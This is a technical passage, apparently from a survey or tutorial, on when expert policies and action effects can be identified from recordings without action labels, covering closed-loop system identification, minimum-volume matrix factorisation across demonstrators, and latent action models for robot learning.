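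*Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) studies a case closer to imitation. The experimenter records the inputs and outputs but doesn't know the feedback law, perhaps because a human operator provides the feedback, and can't add a measurable excitation. The operator's actions can supply the missing excitation if they include random variation unrelated to the plant's disturbances. If there is also a delay somewhere in the loop, the experimenter can identify both the plant and the operator's policy from the recordings.

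The result changes if the operator also reacts to the disturbances directly, like a driver who feels a gust before the car moves. Anderson and Gevers show that, under suitable conditions, the plant can still be identified from the recordings, but several feedback laws fit them equally well. Action labels identify a policy only if the recording also includes what the policy responds to.

### When disturbances are enough

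A plant can be identified from data collected under a controller with no randomness of its own, if the controller is complex enough. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues prove in *Identification and the information matrix* how complex it must be for ARMAX models, a widely used family in which the next output depends linearly on the last n_a outputs and the last n_b inputs, plus noise that may be correlated over time. The controller computes each input from the current output, the n_x outputs before it and the n_y previous inputs. Apart from some exceptional parameter values, the plant's own disturbances provide enough information to identify it if and only if n_x ≥ n_a or n_y ≥ n_b.

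In the car, n_a and n_b are both 1. A driver who responds only to the current offset has n_x = n_y = 0, so the condition fails, as the calculation with M showed. A driver who also responds to the previous offset has n_x = 1 and meets the condition, because the steering is no longer a fixed multiple of the current offset. But if the engineer allows the car's next offset to depend on the last two offsets, n_a becomes 2 and the condition fails for this driver too.

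When the controller is too simple, the excitation must be rich enough to compensate. Gevers and colleagues measure richness roughly by counting frequencies, so a constant signal has richness 1 and a sine wave has richness 2. The richness must be at least the smaller of n_a − n_x and n_b − n_y, and almost any signal that meets this requirement is enough. For the driver who responds only to the current offset, the requirement is 1, so it would be enough to aim for a constant distance from the middle of the lane.

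The researchers checked the theorem on a simulated plant with four parameters and 100,000 samples. With one controller, the data identified all four parameters without excitation, while a simpler controller needed a constant signal. The researchers then added two unnecessary parameters to the model and kept the simpler controller. With the constant signal, the data determined only five of the six directions in which the parameters could vary. With a sine wave instead, they determined all six. The plant was the same throughout, so the amount of excitation required depends on the model the engineer chooses.

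Identification also requires less excitation than some engineers once thought. According to Bazanella and colleagues, they had concluded from a 1970s theorem that a system with several reference signals needs excitation at every one, but the theorem used an unnecessarily strict definition of identifiability. The modern approach separates two requirements: different parameter values must describe different plants, and the experiment must make those plants behave differently. The car model meets the first requirement, but data from a driver who always corrects half the offset does not meet the second.

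### A test for hidden ties

Few models are simple enough for an engineer to find these ambiguities by hand. A computer can look for them as follows:

1. List the unknown parameters of the policy and the transition model, and choose plausible values for them.
2. Express the quantities that unlimited data would reveal, such as the shares p_s, as functions of the parameters.
3. Calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the derivative of each of these quantities with respect to each parameter.
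4. Compare the Jacobian's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, with the number of parameters.

If the two numbers are equal, no other nearby parameter values fit the same data. If the rank is lower, some combination of small parameter changes leaves the predictions unchanged to first order, and the computer can identify that combination.

For the three cells of the corridor, the Jacobian has three rows and four columns, so its rank is at most 3. The derivative of p_s is 1 − 2e with respect to π_s and 1 − 2π_s with respect to e. Near e = 0.1, lowering e by 0.01 leaves the shares unchanged if the probability of choosing left falls by about 0.006 in cell 5 and 0.0125 in cell 6, and rises by 0.003 in cell 7. If the observer knows that the expert is deterministic in cell 6, the probability of choosing left there is no longer an unknown. The three remaining columns are independent,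 so the policy is identifiable by this test.

The test can also show that part of a policy is identifiable when the rest is not. If the agent moves left and right equally often from some cell, the expert must choose left there with probability 0.5 at any slip rate below 0.5. The combined change in slip rate and policy that keeps the distribution of observed moves the same therefore leaves the policy at that cell unchanged.

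The Fisher information matrix adds the amount of data and the noise to the same calculation. For a car whose steering is on record, it is

I = (1/σ²) Σ [x², xu; xu, u²],

where the semicolon separates the rows, σ² is the variance of the gusts' effect and the sum runs over the recorded steps. If u = −kx, the determinant is zero. The direction without information raises a by k for every unit added to b, which is the substitution with M again.

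The estimate can be poor even when the matrix has full rank. Suppose the passenger's nudges are only 1% as large as the effect of the gusts, the recording has 10,000 steps, and a and b are really both 1. The matrix has full rank, but the car with the disconnected wheel has an expected log-likelihood only 0.5 below that of the true car. By comparison, changing a to 0.5 without changing b lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 1,667. The likelihood has a long, nearly flat ridge, and a fitting program may stop almost anywhere along it. Engineers should therefore check both the rank of the matrix and its smallest eigenvalue, and run the program from several starting points.

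Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, prove a lower bound on the performance lost when someone designs a new controller from such weakly informative data. The bound falls with more data and a higher signal-to-noise ratio. In one family of linear systems, it quadruples with each additional state variable, so the data required can grow exponentially even though every system in the family follows a simple formula.

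The rank test examines only small changes, so it can miss a second solution far from the first. In Hu and Xin's model, swapping the two actions gives an equally good fit, no matter how high the rank is. The test also assumes that the model's form is correct.

### When the assumed form is wrong

An observer cannot refute the assumption of a shared slip rate from the recordings, because a rate of zero fits any set of shares. Suppose that the expert is deterministic in cell 6, where e is 0.1, but that cell 5 has a worn floor with a slip rate of 0.2. The expert must then choose left in cell 5 with probability 0.83. An observer who assumed one slip rate for the whole corridor would fit the recordings perfectly but conclude that this probability is 0.75. The true probability lies outside even the cautious range of 0.70 to 0.75.

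The shortcut with the constant target is similarly fragile, because it identifies the car only when the model has no constant term. If the road may also slope and push the car sideways by an unknown fixed amount, the engineer can choose that amount to cancel the target's effect, and the car can no longer be identified.

Assumptions about noise can have an even larger effect. Gevers and colleagues also consider the output-error model, in which nothing disturbs the plant itself and all the noise is in the measurements. With u on record, any controller that reacts to the measurements at all then makes the plant identifiable. For the car, this form would identify something about the policy even without u. Let z be the true offset and y = z + v the measurement, where v is the sensor's error, and suppose the driver steers by the same measurement, so that u = −ky. Eliminating z from z' = az + bu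 gives

y' = (a − bk)y + v' − av.

The previous error v appears with the coefficient a, so the measurements determine both a and a − bk, and therefore their difference bk, provided that a is between −1 and 1 and the steering has some effect.

Suppose an analyst applies this model to the original film, in which gusts push the car, the sensor is perfect, and a, b and k are 1, 1 and 0.5. That film follows x' = 0.5x + w, with no separate term for the previous disturbance. The analyst concludes that a is 0 and bk is −0.5. These values imply that the car would return to the middle of the lane in a single step without steering, and that the driver keeps steering it halfway back out. The inferred policy has the wrong sign, even though the estimate is unique, the Jacobian has full rank and the model fits perfectly.

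The Linköping exercises show a similar bias when the input is recorded. Students receive 10,000 measurements from a closed loop and fit an output-error model with the correct number of parameters for the plant. The fitted model is very different from the true system because it cannot describe the noise. A Box–Jenkins model, which has separate parameters for the noise, comes very close. However, Gevers and colleagues prove that some of these noise parameters mean that the experiment needs a more complex controller or more excitation. In their simulation with one simple controller, the Box–Jenkins model needed a sine wave as excitation, whereas an output-error model would have needed none.

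## Using differences between demonstrators

An observer who has no formula for the transition model may still have recordings of several people in the same world. Suppose demonstrator A steps left from cell 5 of the corridor on 70% of visits and demonstrator B on 20%. The floor is the same for both, so the difference must come from their choices. Schur builds a method on this idea. The transition model stays unknown and can take any form, but it has to be the same for every demonstrator, so it can no longer absorb everything. (A television whose channels change differently depending on who is at home is probably not broken.)

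### The factorisation at one state

Take a state s with k actions and m demonstrators. Let P_s be the matrix whose columns give each demonstrator's probabilities of moving to each next state. As before, T_s has one column per action. Π_s has one column per demonstrator, which lists that demonstrator's policy in s. Then

P_s = T_s Π_s.

The observer knows P_s and wants to recover both matrices on the right-hand side. Statisticians call this nonnegative matrix factorisation, because no entry may be negative. Analysts of satellite images solve the same problem when each pixel's spectrum is a mixture of the spectra of grass, soil and water. Each demonstrator corresponds to a pixel, and each action corresponds to a material.

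In cell 5 there are now two observed numbers and four unknowns, so several factorisations still fit.

| Explanation | "Left" moves them left | "Right" moves them left | A chooses left | B chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect moves | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Slippery floor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Decisive people | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second demonstrator still rules out a lot. Any policy would fit A's recordings alone, but adding B's excludes a floor on which both actions have the same effect. If "left" means the action that more often leads left, it must do so at least 70% of the time, and "right" must lead left at most 20% of the time. A's probability of choosing left is then between 0.625 and 1, and B's is between 0 and 0.29.

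### Choosing the smallest volume

Each demonstrator's distribution of next states is a weighted average of the actions' distributions. With three actions, it lies inside a triangle whose corners are the actions' distributions. Many triangles enclose the same points, and the smallest-volume criterion selects the one with the smallest area. For any number of actions, the criterion minimises det(TᵀT). In the corridor, this determinant is the square of the difference between the two actions' probabilities of moving left. It is 1 for perfect moves, 0.64 for the slippery floor and 0.25 for the decisive people, so the criterion selects the last row of the table.

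*Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) explains that minimising the volume of one factor is equivalent to maximising that of the other. In cell 5, the difference between the actions' effects times the difference between the two policies is always 0.5. The criterion makes the actions as similar as the data allow, which makes the demonstrators as different as possible. Assuming perfect moves has the opposite effect, making the actions as different as possible and the demonstrators as similar as the data allow.

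If A and B actually mix their actions on the slippery floor, the criterion wrongly identifies A as the single-minded expert from the earlier example, and an imitator that copies A will step left too often.

Schur proves that the criterion recovers T_s and Π_s, up to the names of the actions, under these assumptions:

- The demonstrator's identity affects the next state only through the action.
- The columns of T_s are linearly independent, so the actions have distinguishable effects.
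- The policies in s are "sufficiently scattered", which requires at least as many demonstrators as actions.

In the proof, T′ and Π′ are another pair that also fits. Because the actions' effects are independent and the policies vary enough, there is an invertible matrix A with Π′ = AΠ and T′ = TA⁻¹. The entries of AΠ must be nonnegative. If the policies are sufficiently scattered, this implies that the determinant of A lies between −1 and 1, and reaches either limit only if A just reorders the actions. The volume of T′ is the volume of T divided by det(A)², so any factorisation that differs from the true one by more than the order of the actions has a larger volume.

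This argument builds on *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* by Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017). They consider it a drawback that the original smallest-volume method requires each data point's weights to add up to 1, because in many applications they don't. Policies, however, meet this requirement automatically.

At one step, Schur's proof for finitely many observations treats any factorisation that fits as unique up to renaming, but the theorem it cites covers only the factorisation of smallest volume. Suppose one demonstrator always chooses left and another always chooses right on the slippery floor, which gives leftward shares of 90% and 10%. These policies are as scattered as possible, but the same recordings also fit a floor that never slips and demonstrators who choose left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Only the preference for a small volume rules out this second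 explanation.

### What "sufficiently scattered" requires

Fu and colleagues state the standard definition in terms of cones of vectors. For policies, its main condition amounts to requiring that every policy whose squared choice probabilities add up to at most 1/(k − 1) be a weighted average of the demonstrators' policies. A second condition excludes borderline cases.

With two actions, the limit is 1, and no policy exceeds it. Averages of the demonstrators' policies must therefore cover every possible policy, including "always left" and "always right". An average can equal "always left" only if some demonstrator always goes left, and the same holds for "always right", so the theorem requires a specialist for each action. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) confirms that, for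 two components, being sufficiently scattered is equivalent to separability, the older and generally stricter assumption that each component appears somewhere in pure form. The decisive answer for A and B is therefore correct exactly when one of them always goes left and the other always goes right.

With three or more actions, the method can work without specialists. At a junction with three exits, for example, six demonstrators might each take one exit 75% of the time and another 25%, with each demonstrator having a different one of the six possible combinations. The limit on the sum of squares is now 1/2. Every policy within that limit is a weighted average of the six demonstrators' policies, and none chooses any exit more than two thirds of the time.

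If the demonstrators divided their choices 60 to 40 instead, the condition would fail, because the policy (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) is within the limit but nobody chooses any exit more than 60% of the time. A triangle with 64% of the true triangle's area encloses all six policies. If each choice leads to the intended exit 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time, this smaller triangle corresponds to a valid transition model, so the criterion rejects the true model.

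Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, give a simpler necessary condition. Applied to policies, it requires that for each action, at least k − 1 demonstrators never take it. This fails if people occasionally press the wrong button, and under any model of human choice that gives every action some probability. However, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) notes that the region the data must cover shrinks rapidly as the number of components grows, and suggests that many data sets will meet the sufficiently scattered condition.

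The condition is harder to meet when the demonstrators are experts. Competent drivers all steer away from a ditch, so their policies at the edge of the road are nearly identical, and the theorem would require a driver who reliably steers into the ditch. In any state s where all the demonstrators have the same policy, the columns of P_s are identical and the recordings contain no more information than those of one person.

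### Near misses and noise

The criterion's error may be small if the most extreme demonstrators come close to always choosing one action. If the two most extreme demonstrators on the slippery floor choose left 95% and 5% of the time, the criterion estimates a success rate of 0.86 instead of the true 0.90, and policies of 1 and 0 instead of 0.95 and 0.05. If they choose left 70% and 30% of the time, the estimated success rate falls to 0.66. Additional demonstrators help only if they widen the range. Barbarino and colleagues mention that the criterion gives the maximum-likelihood answer if all possible policies are equally common among the demonstrators. Among nineteen people drawn from such a population, the two most extreme would, on average, choose left 95% and 5% of the time.

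The observer cannot check the condition in advance, because it concerns the policies that the method is meant to find. The fitted policies cannot be used to check it either, because with two actions the criterion always returns two specialists. Gillis and Luce note that the check is NP-hard in general even when the policies are known, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In their tests, however, commercial optimisation software took 6.3 seconds or less on average with up to ten actions and ten times as many columns, which here would be demonstrators.

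The theorem also assumes exact frequencies. The criterion must enclose every observed point, so the luckiest demonstrator can inflate the estimated success rate. Similarly, the cell with the fewest slips can mislead an observer who assumes that every cell has the same slip rate. Barbarino and colleagues recall an earlier proof that, under the basic condition alone, an arbitrarily small error in the data can lead to an answer far from the truth.

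Their own contribution is a guarantee for a version that tolerates small misfits. The policies must cover a larger region than the basic condition requires, and the permitted noise falls to zero as this extra coverage shrinks to zero. The error bound grows with the square root of the noise in general, but is proportional to the noise if every action has a specialist. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many visits in general and four times as many with specialists.

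### One set of names for all states

Because the factorisation is done separately in each state, the names of the actions could still change from one state to the next. Schur rules this out by assuming that each action's effects vary continuously with the state, that no two actions ever have the same effect, and that the observer considers only models with the same continuity. The effects of "action 1" must then be similar at nearby states, but swapping its name with another action's would make them jump by at least the distance between the two actions' effects. The names must therefore stay the same in a small neighbourhood of any state, and across the whole space if it is connected (not split into separate pieces).

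The numbered cells of the corridor are separate pieces, so the theorem does not help there, but it applies to a robot that moves freely on a floor. If the data come from several unconnected game levels, the actions are named separately in each level. Schur adds that the assumptions may fail on a small set of states, as long as the remaining states are connected, which depends on the shape of the space. If two actions have the same effect at a single point on a plane, the observer can follow the names around that point, but on a line there is no way around it, so the names may change from one side to the other.

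Once the learned actions are named consistently across the whole space, a few action labels from one place are enough to match those names to the real actions everywhere. An imitator with access to the controls could instead try each action and see which learned effect it matches. *Action-Free Offline RL via Demonstrator Diversity*, the conference version of these results, describes this matching as the only task left for interaction with the environment.

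### From the theorem to a training objective

With camera images, the observer can't tabulate next-state probabilities. Schur replaces TᵀT with a matrix of similarities between the actions' predicted next observations, and extends the uniqueness theorem to that case. For practical use, the paper proposes two neural networks. One predicts the next observation from the current one and a latent action, and the other predicts the latent action from the observation and the demonstrator's identity. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

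1. The negative log-likelihood of the recorded next observations.
2. The logarithm of the volume, with a small constant ε added to keep it finite.
3. A penalty if the demonstrators' policies become too similar or an action goes unused.
4. If some action labels are available, the log loss on those labels.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this objective works. The second term looks hard to tune. If the model merges the two actions in cell 5, it has to predict a leftward share of 45% for both demonstrators, which raises the first term by 0.13. With ε at one millionth, the merger also lowers the second term by about 12. Even at a weight of 0.1, that lowers the objective by 1.2, far more than the 0.13 added by the first term. Schur intends the third term to prevent collapse, but it depends only on the policies, which can stay completely different even when the actions'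 effects merge. The weight on the volume therefore has to be small enough for the first term to prevent the merger.

The networks also give every action a positive probability, so their policies can approach but never reach the zero probabilities the theorem requires.

### Demonstrators who differ in body or equipment

Economists call the first of Schur's assumptions an exclusion restriction, because it excludes any direct influence of identity on the outcome. If it is false, the method fails without warning. Suppose two people both choose left 75% of the time in cell 5, but the stronger one succeeds in 90% of moves and the weaker one in 60%, so their leftward shares are 70% and 55%. Their policies are identical, yet in the smallest-volume answer the stronger one always chooses left and the weaker one always chooses right. A different criterion would not avoid the error, because under any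 shared floor that fits these shares, the policies must differ by at least 0.15.

Such differences are common in robotics. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) considers demonstrators with different joints or body structures, and trains a three-jointed arm on demonstrations from a seven-jointed one. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) mixes good and poor demonstrations from a three-jointed arm with good ones from a seven-jointed arm. Comparing the good and poor demonstrations from the three-jointed arm could satisfy the exclusion assumption, but comparing the two arms would not. Both papers give more weight to demonstrations that are useful to the imitator. This weighting, like the feasibility weighting described earlier, does not reveal what the demonstrators chose.

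People with identical bodies can also violate the assumption if they face different conditions. If one driver is filmed only on windy days, the method will attribute the wind's effect to that driver's steering.

The recordings sometimes reveal a violation. With two shared actions, all the demonstrators' distributions over next states must lie on one line segment, which is a restriction if there are at least three demonstrators and three possible next states. Suppose most people slip backwards when a move fails, but a weak one stays put. No mixture of the other people's outcomes includes staying put, so two shared actions cannot explain the data. However, an observer who doesn't know how many actions there are could add a third action, "stay," and fit the data again. In cell 5, even the original violation is undetectable because there are only two possible next states.

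A better safeguard is to choose demonstrators who differ only in what they are trying to do. One person could walk the corridor several times under different instructions, and each instruction would count as a separate demonstrator with the same body. Hu and Xin's comparison of the same governors early and late in their terms uses the same idea. If the equipment varies, the observer can include it in the state and compare only people who drove the same car, but then the observer needs a varied enough group of drivers for each car.

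### Finding out what the agents control

Differences between agents can also show which parts of an image matter. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) studies observations that mix a state the agent controls with exogenous changes such as a flickering lamp or passing strangers. Given a single data set without actions, a learner generally cannot separate the two efficiently. But if two agents with different policies act in the same environment, the parts they control will change differently in the two data sets, while the lamp flickers in the same way in both.

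The CRAFT algorithm trains a network for each time step to estimate, from two successive observations, the log-odds that agent A rather than agent B produced them. Suppose both agents start in the same place, A goes left 75% of the time and B 25%, and there are equally many recordings of each. With enough data, the network's output is about 1.1 for every leftward step and −1.1 for every rightward one, whatever the lamp is doing. The outputs form two clusters, each corresponding to one controllable next state. Within each cluster, CRAFT then clusters the recordings by their next step, and it repeats this until the recordings end. If a classifier cannot distinguish the observations at the end of two different routes, CRAFT treats them as the same state.

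Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of data this requires does not depend explicitly on the size of the exogenous part, but it depends strongly on how different the agents are. If α is the smallest gap between the clusters that follow the same state, the bound is proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies the bound by sixteen.

They tested CRAFT on a simulated environment with 30 time steps and observations of 128 bits in shuffled order. One bit was the controllable state, which the agent set directly with its action. The others combined that bit with random processes. Agent A acted at random, and agent B left the bit unchanged three quarters of the time. The learner had to find the controllable bit or, failing that, one closely related to it.

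| Method | 500 recordings per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | >99.9% |
| Best single bit for predicting the agent | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Best pair of successive bits for predicting the agent | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

The last method did slightly better than CRAFT with the least data, but its accuracy fell as the data increased. The problem includes a decoy that flips whenever the controllable bit flips but starts at a random value. The decoy is about as informative as the controllable bit about which agent is acting, but it contains no information about the state. CRAFT avoids the decoy because it starts from a known first state and builds up the later states from there. Levine and colleagues designed this toy problem to defeat the two shortcuts, and they present it as a test of feasibility.

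CRAFT needs only two agents, however many actions there are, because it solves an easier problem than Schur's. It assumes that the controllable state changes deterministically, so the share of steps to each next state is already the agent's policy. On the slippery floor, it would treat slips as choices, as the explanation with perfect moves does. However, it can find the state within a complicated image, whereas Schur's factorisation treats the whole observation as the state.

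The two agents must also differ in every controllable state, which Levine and colleagues concede may be impractical with only two. CRAFT also needs its own version of the exclusion assumption. If agent B's camera were slightly darker, brightness alone would show which agent was acting, and the network could ignore everything else. A related problem is that the learned state may include things the agents react to but don't control, such as a traffic light. Levine and colleagues suggest this could be useful, since a feature that experts respond to may matter for the task.

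## Learning an action code and a transition model together from video

Most video on the internet comes without action labels, a formula for the dynamics or a reliable note of who is acting. Engineers can still learn from it with a latent action model, which invents its own codes for the actions. The model consists of two neural networks. The inverse dynamics model I takes two successive frames, s and s', and compresses the change between them into a short code z, the latent action. The forward model F takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the average of

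‖s' − F(s, I(s, s'))‖²,

the squared difference between the real second frame and the predicted one.

This method leaves both the actions and the transition model free, but it constrains them by limiting the size of the code. The forward model already has the first frame, so a small code is best used for what that frame does not reveal. If the agent's choice is the only thing that frame leaves open, the shortest description of the change is the action itself.

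Suppose moves in the corridor never fail and the code has two possible values. The networks fit the recordings perfectly if code 1 stands for a step to the left and code 2 for a step to the right. If an agent steps left on 70% of its visits to cell 5, the code is then 1 on 70% of those visits, and a policy trained to output the codes gives code 1 a probability of 0.7 there. A few labelled steps show that code 1 means "left".

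### The LAPO method

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, turned this idea into a complete method for imitation, called LAPO, which has four steps:

1. Train the inverse dynamics model and the forward model on video without actions.
2. Use the inverse dynamics model to label every transition in the same video with a code.
3. Train a policy to output the code from the current frame, as in ordinary behavioural cloning.
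4. Train a small decoder to turn codes into real actions, using labelled steps, trial and error in the environment, or both.

LAPO uses vector quantisation to keep the code small. It replaces each output of the inverse dynamics model with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a limited list of vectors. This also makes the networks more likely to reuse the same codes in different parts of a game.

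Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, using about 8 million frames of expert play. When they fine-tuned the policy by letting it play, it matched the experts' average performance within 4 million frames, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm starting from scratch reached 44% of that performance in the same number of frames. A decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled steps, without access to the games, did as well as that algorithm did after 4 million frames.

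Beyond a certain point, more labels stopped helping the decoder. Schmidt and Jiang suspect this is because the decoder receives only the code, and the same code can stand for different actions in different states. Conversely, each real action in the game BigFish had four separate clusters of codes. In games that show only part of the level, the code also had to carry information about scenery coming into view, which the forward model could not predict from the previous frame.

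### Robots and world models that use latent actions

Many robot developers now use latent actions to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. They first train the model to predict latent actions from video, then fine-tune it on demonstrations with real commands. In *ConLA* (2026), for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict which codebook entry the inverse dynamics model assigned to the next stretch of a video. This two-stage approach goes back to a method called LAPA, and the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists it among four lines of research behind current models that combine video prediction with robot control.

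NVIDIA's humanoid robot model needs an action label for every training example, and *GR00T N1* (2025) explains how its developers label human video. They train a latent action model on video of both people and robots, then treat the clips it labels as if they came from another type of robot.

World models, which predict video from actions, use the codes in place of real actions. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person human video. They then reset the layer that receives the latent actions and trained it on real actions from the target robot. In *CLAP*, Shorinwa (2026) similarly uses latent actions first and then the positions of the robot's hand. With *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), a user can extract the codes from a video, replace the person in the first frame with a robot, and generate a video of the robot making the same movement.

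*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single pretrained video model as both the inverse dynamics model and the forward model. The model condenses its internal description of a clip from about 8.8 million numbers to a code of 4,096. A robot policy pretrained on these codes stacked three blocks in 76.7% of attempts and put shoes in a box in 90.0%, compared with 23.3% and 33.3% for an existing model, π0.5.

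These robots all eventually train on labelled demonstrations, so their success rates show that the codes are a useful starting point, but not whether the codes match what the people in the videos chose to do. Reported savings in labels also need careful reading. For example, *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports experiments that use 10% of the robot demonstrations, but the latent action model had already trained on video of all of them.

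The codes have changed since LAPO. LAPA used a codebook, but DreamDojo and Li and colleagues' model use continuous codes, which are lists of numbers that can take any value. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on varied web video. Models with codebooks predicted hardly better than a model with no code, and rendered a man walking into the scene as a blob. Models with continuous codes captured him, even when the researchers limited the codes' content by adding noise or pushing most of the numbers towards zero.

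### Two degenerate solutions

Lachapelle describes two ways for the networks to predict every frame perfectly while the codes remain useless. In the first, nothing limits the code, so the inverse dynamics model can output the second frame itself and the forward model can pass it on, giving z = s' and F(s, z) = z. In the corridor, the code is the number of the next cell. Code 4 means "left" if the agent is in cell 5 and "right" if it is in cell 3, so a decoder that receives only the code cannot turn it into an action. A decoder that also received the current cell could, but would have to learn from the labelled steps alone which action connects each pair of cells.

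A codebook prevents exact copying because it has far fewer entries than there are possible frames. Li and colleagues explain that a continuous code with too much capacity can leak the future frame, while one with too little cannot describe the movement. Garrido and colleagues tested for copying by splicing unrelated videos together. At the cut, the forward model can predict the new scene only if the code contains it. The prediction error at the cuts was at least twice its normal level for every model, so none of the codes held a full frame, although the higher-capacity ones carried a little of the new scene.

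In the other degenerate solution, the code carries no information. If the expert's policy is deterministic, the forward model can learn the policy as part of the dynamics and predict s' from s alone, as in the earlier case of an expert who always goes left. The inverse dynamics model may then give every transition the same code.

Li and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Their video model had already learned how scenes usually continue, and when they trained it on familiar video, it made its predictions without using the codes. They solved this by pairing each clip with a retimed copy that starts from the same frame but pauses, changes speed or runs backwards. The model has to generate both clips from that frame and the same random noise, so only the code can account for the difference. They also used real action labels from two of their 46 data sources to tie the codes to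 the movement of the robot's hand. Retiming varies the speed and direction of a recorded movement, but it cannot show the robot reaching for a different object.

Gao and colleagues argue that expert demonstrations vary too little in intention for a world model to learn to respond to actions. Training on more varied behaviour addresses this problem directly, and *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) suggests collecting more exploratory recordings.

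### Lachapelle's theorem

Lachapelle proves that under certain conditions neither failure can occur. The analysis assumes a finite set of codes and an inverse dynamics model that may spread its probability over several of them. Let q(z|s,s') be the probability it gives to code z. With unlimited data, training minimises the average over all transitions of

Σ_z q(z|s,s') ‖s' − F(s,z)‖² + β H(q),

where β is a positive weight and H(q) = −Σ_z q(z|s,s') log q(z|s,s') is the entropy, which is zero when a single code has all the probability. The entropy term matters when there are spare codes. With three codes for two actions, the model could otherwise choose between codes 1 and 3 at random for every leftward step without losing accuracy.

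The theorem is about three properties that make the codes useful:

- **Determinism:** in a given state, an action always produces the same code.
- **Disentanglement:** an action's code is the same in every state.
- **Informativeness:** different actions have different codes.

If code 1 stands for left in one state and right in another, as in the example from the first section, the codes are deterministic but entangled with the state. If every transition has the same code, the codes are deterministic and disentangled but uninformative. When all three properties hold, the latent policy is the expert's policy with the actions renamed, and one labelled step per code is enough to translate it.

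The theorem guarantees the three properties for any networks that minimise the objective, on four assumptions:

1. The state and the action determine the next frame, and for each action the next frame changes continuously with the state.
2. In every state, different actions lead to different next frames.
3. The states in which the expert takes a given action form one connected region.
4. For any two actions the expert uses, these regions overlap.

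There must also be at least as many codes as actions, and the outputs of both networks must vary continuously with their input frames.

The numbered cells of the corridor are separate points, so a trolley on a straight track ten metres long is a better example. The actions "left" and "right" each move it ten centimetres. The first two assumptions imply that some pair of networks brings both terms of the objective to zero, so every optimal pair does too. Zero entropy means that each transition has one code with certainty, so the code is deterministic.

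Disentanglement follows because the probability that a leftward step gets code 1 is a continuous function of the starting position and can only be 0 or 1. The probability is therefore constant along any unbroken stretch of the track, so "left" keeps the same code throughout that stretch.

Suppose, finally, that "left" and "right" shared a code. At a position where the expert uses both, the forward model would make the same prediction for two different outcomes. Its error could not be zero, so the codes must differ.

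### What fails without each assumption

Suppose the trolley's buttons are swapped beyond the five-metre mark, so that "left" drives it right and "right" drives it left. The effect of each button is then no longer continuous along the track. The networks can still predict every frame by using code 1 for all leftward movement, but code 1 then stands for the "left" button before the mark and the "right" button beyond it.

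If two buttons both move the trolley ten centimetres to the left, their transitions are identical and must share a code. In robotics, different controls commonly have the same outcome. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) found at least two different control sequences for 95% of the outcomes they sampled in a simulated task with a cube. As with walking and shuffling left, the imitator cannot tell from the codes which sequence the expert preferred.

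If the recordings come from two separate stretches of track, the region where the expert uses each action is in two pieces. The networks can then use code 1 for "left" on the first stretch and for "right" on the second, as in Lachapelle's example, without any prediction error. A connected track does not guarantee that each action gets a single code. If the expert uses "right" everywhere but "left" only near the two ends, the region for "left" is still in two pieces, and a model with a spare code can use a different code for "left" at each end. The decoder then needs labelled steps from both ends.

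Garrido and colleagues found that the meaning of their latent action codes depended on the state. The codes described movement relative to the camera, so one robot command corresponded to different codes from different viewpoints. To steer their world model with real commands, they trained a small network to translate commands into codes. Given only the command, the network learned to output a code that produced no movement. The translation worked once the network also received the preceding frames, and the world model could then plan simple arm movements about as well as a similar model trained with real actions.

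Without overlap, a single code can stand for opposite actions. For example, an expert might drive to a charging station between the four-metre and six-metre marks, moving right from one side and left from the other. Every recording ends on arrival, so there are no data between the marks. The forward model can use one code to predict rightward movement on one side and leftward movement on the other, because its prediction can change smoothly across the gap. The latent policy is then "always code 1", and a decoder that receives only the code cannot recover both directions.

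### How much the theorem explains

Lachapelle presents the theorem as an explanation of why discrete codes work well in practice. It explains how a finite set of codes can rule out copying without fixing the dynamics in advance, but it does not cover the continuous codes in DreamDojo and other recent systems. It does not fully cover LAPO either, because the proof requires an inverse dynamics model whose probabilities change smoothly from frame to frame, and LAPO's vector quantisation switches abruptly between codebook entries. Lachapelle conjectures that LAPO can therefore give the same action different codes even on an unbroken stretch of states.

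Assuming deterministic dynamics removes much of the original problem. On the corridor's slippery floor, the agent still ends each step in one of two cells, so two codes fit every transition exactly. Code 1 then stands for all leftward steps, including failed attempts to go right, and the latent policy has the value 0.7, as in the explanation with perfect moves, instead of the correct 0.75.

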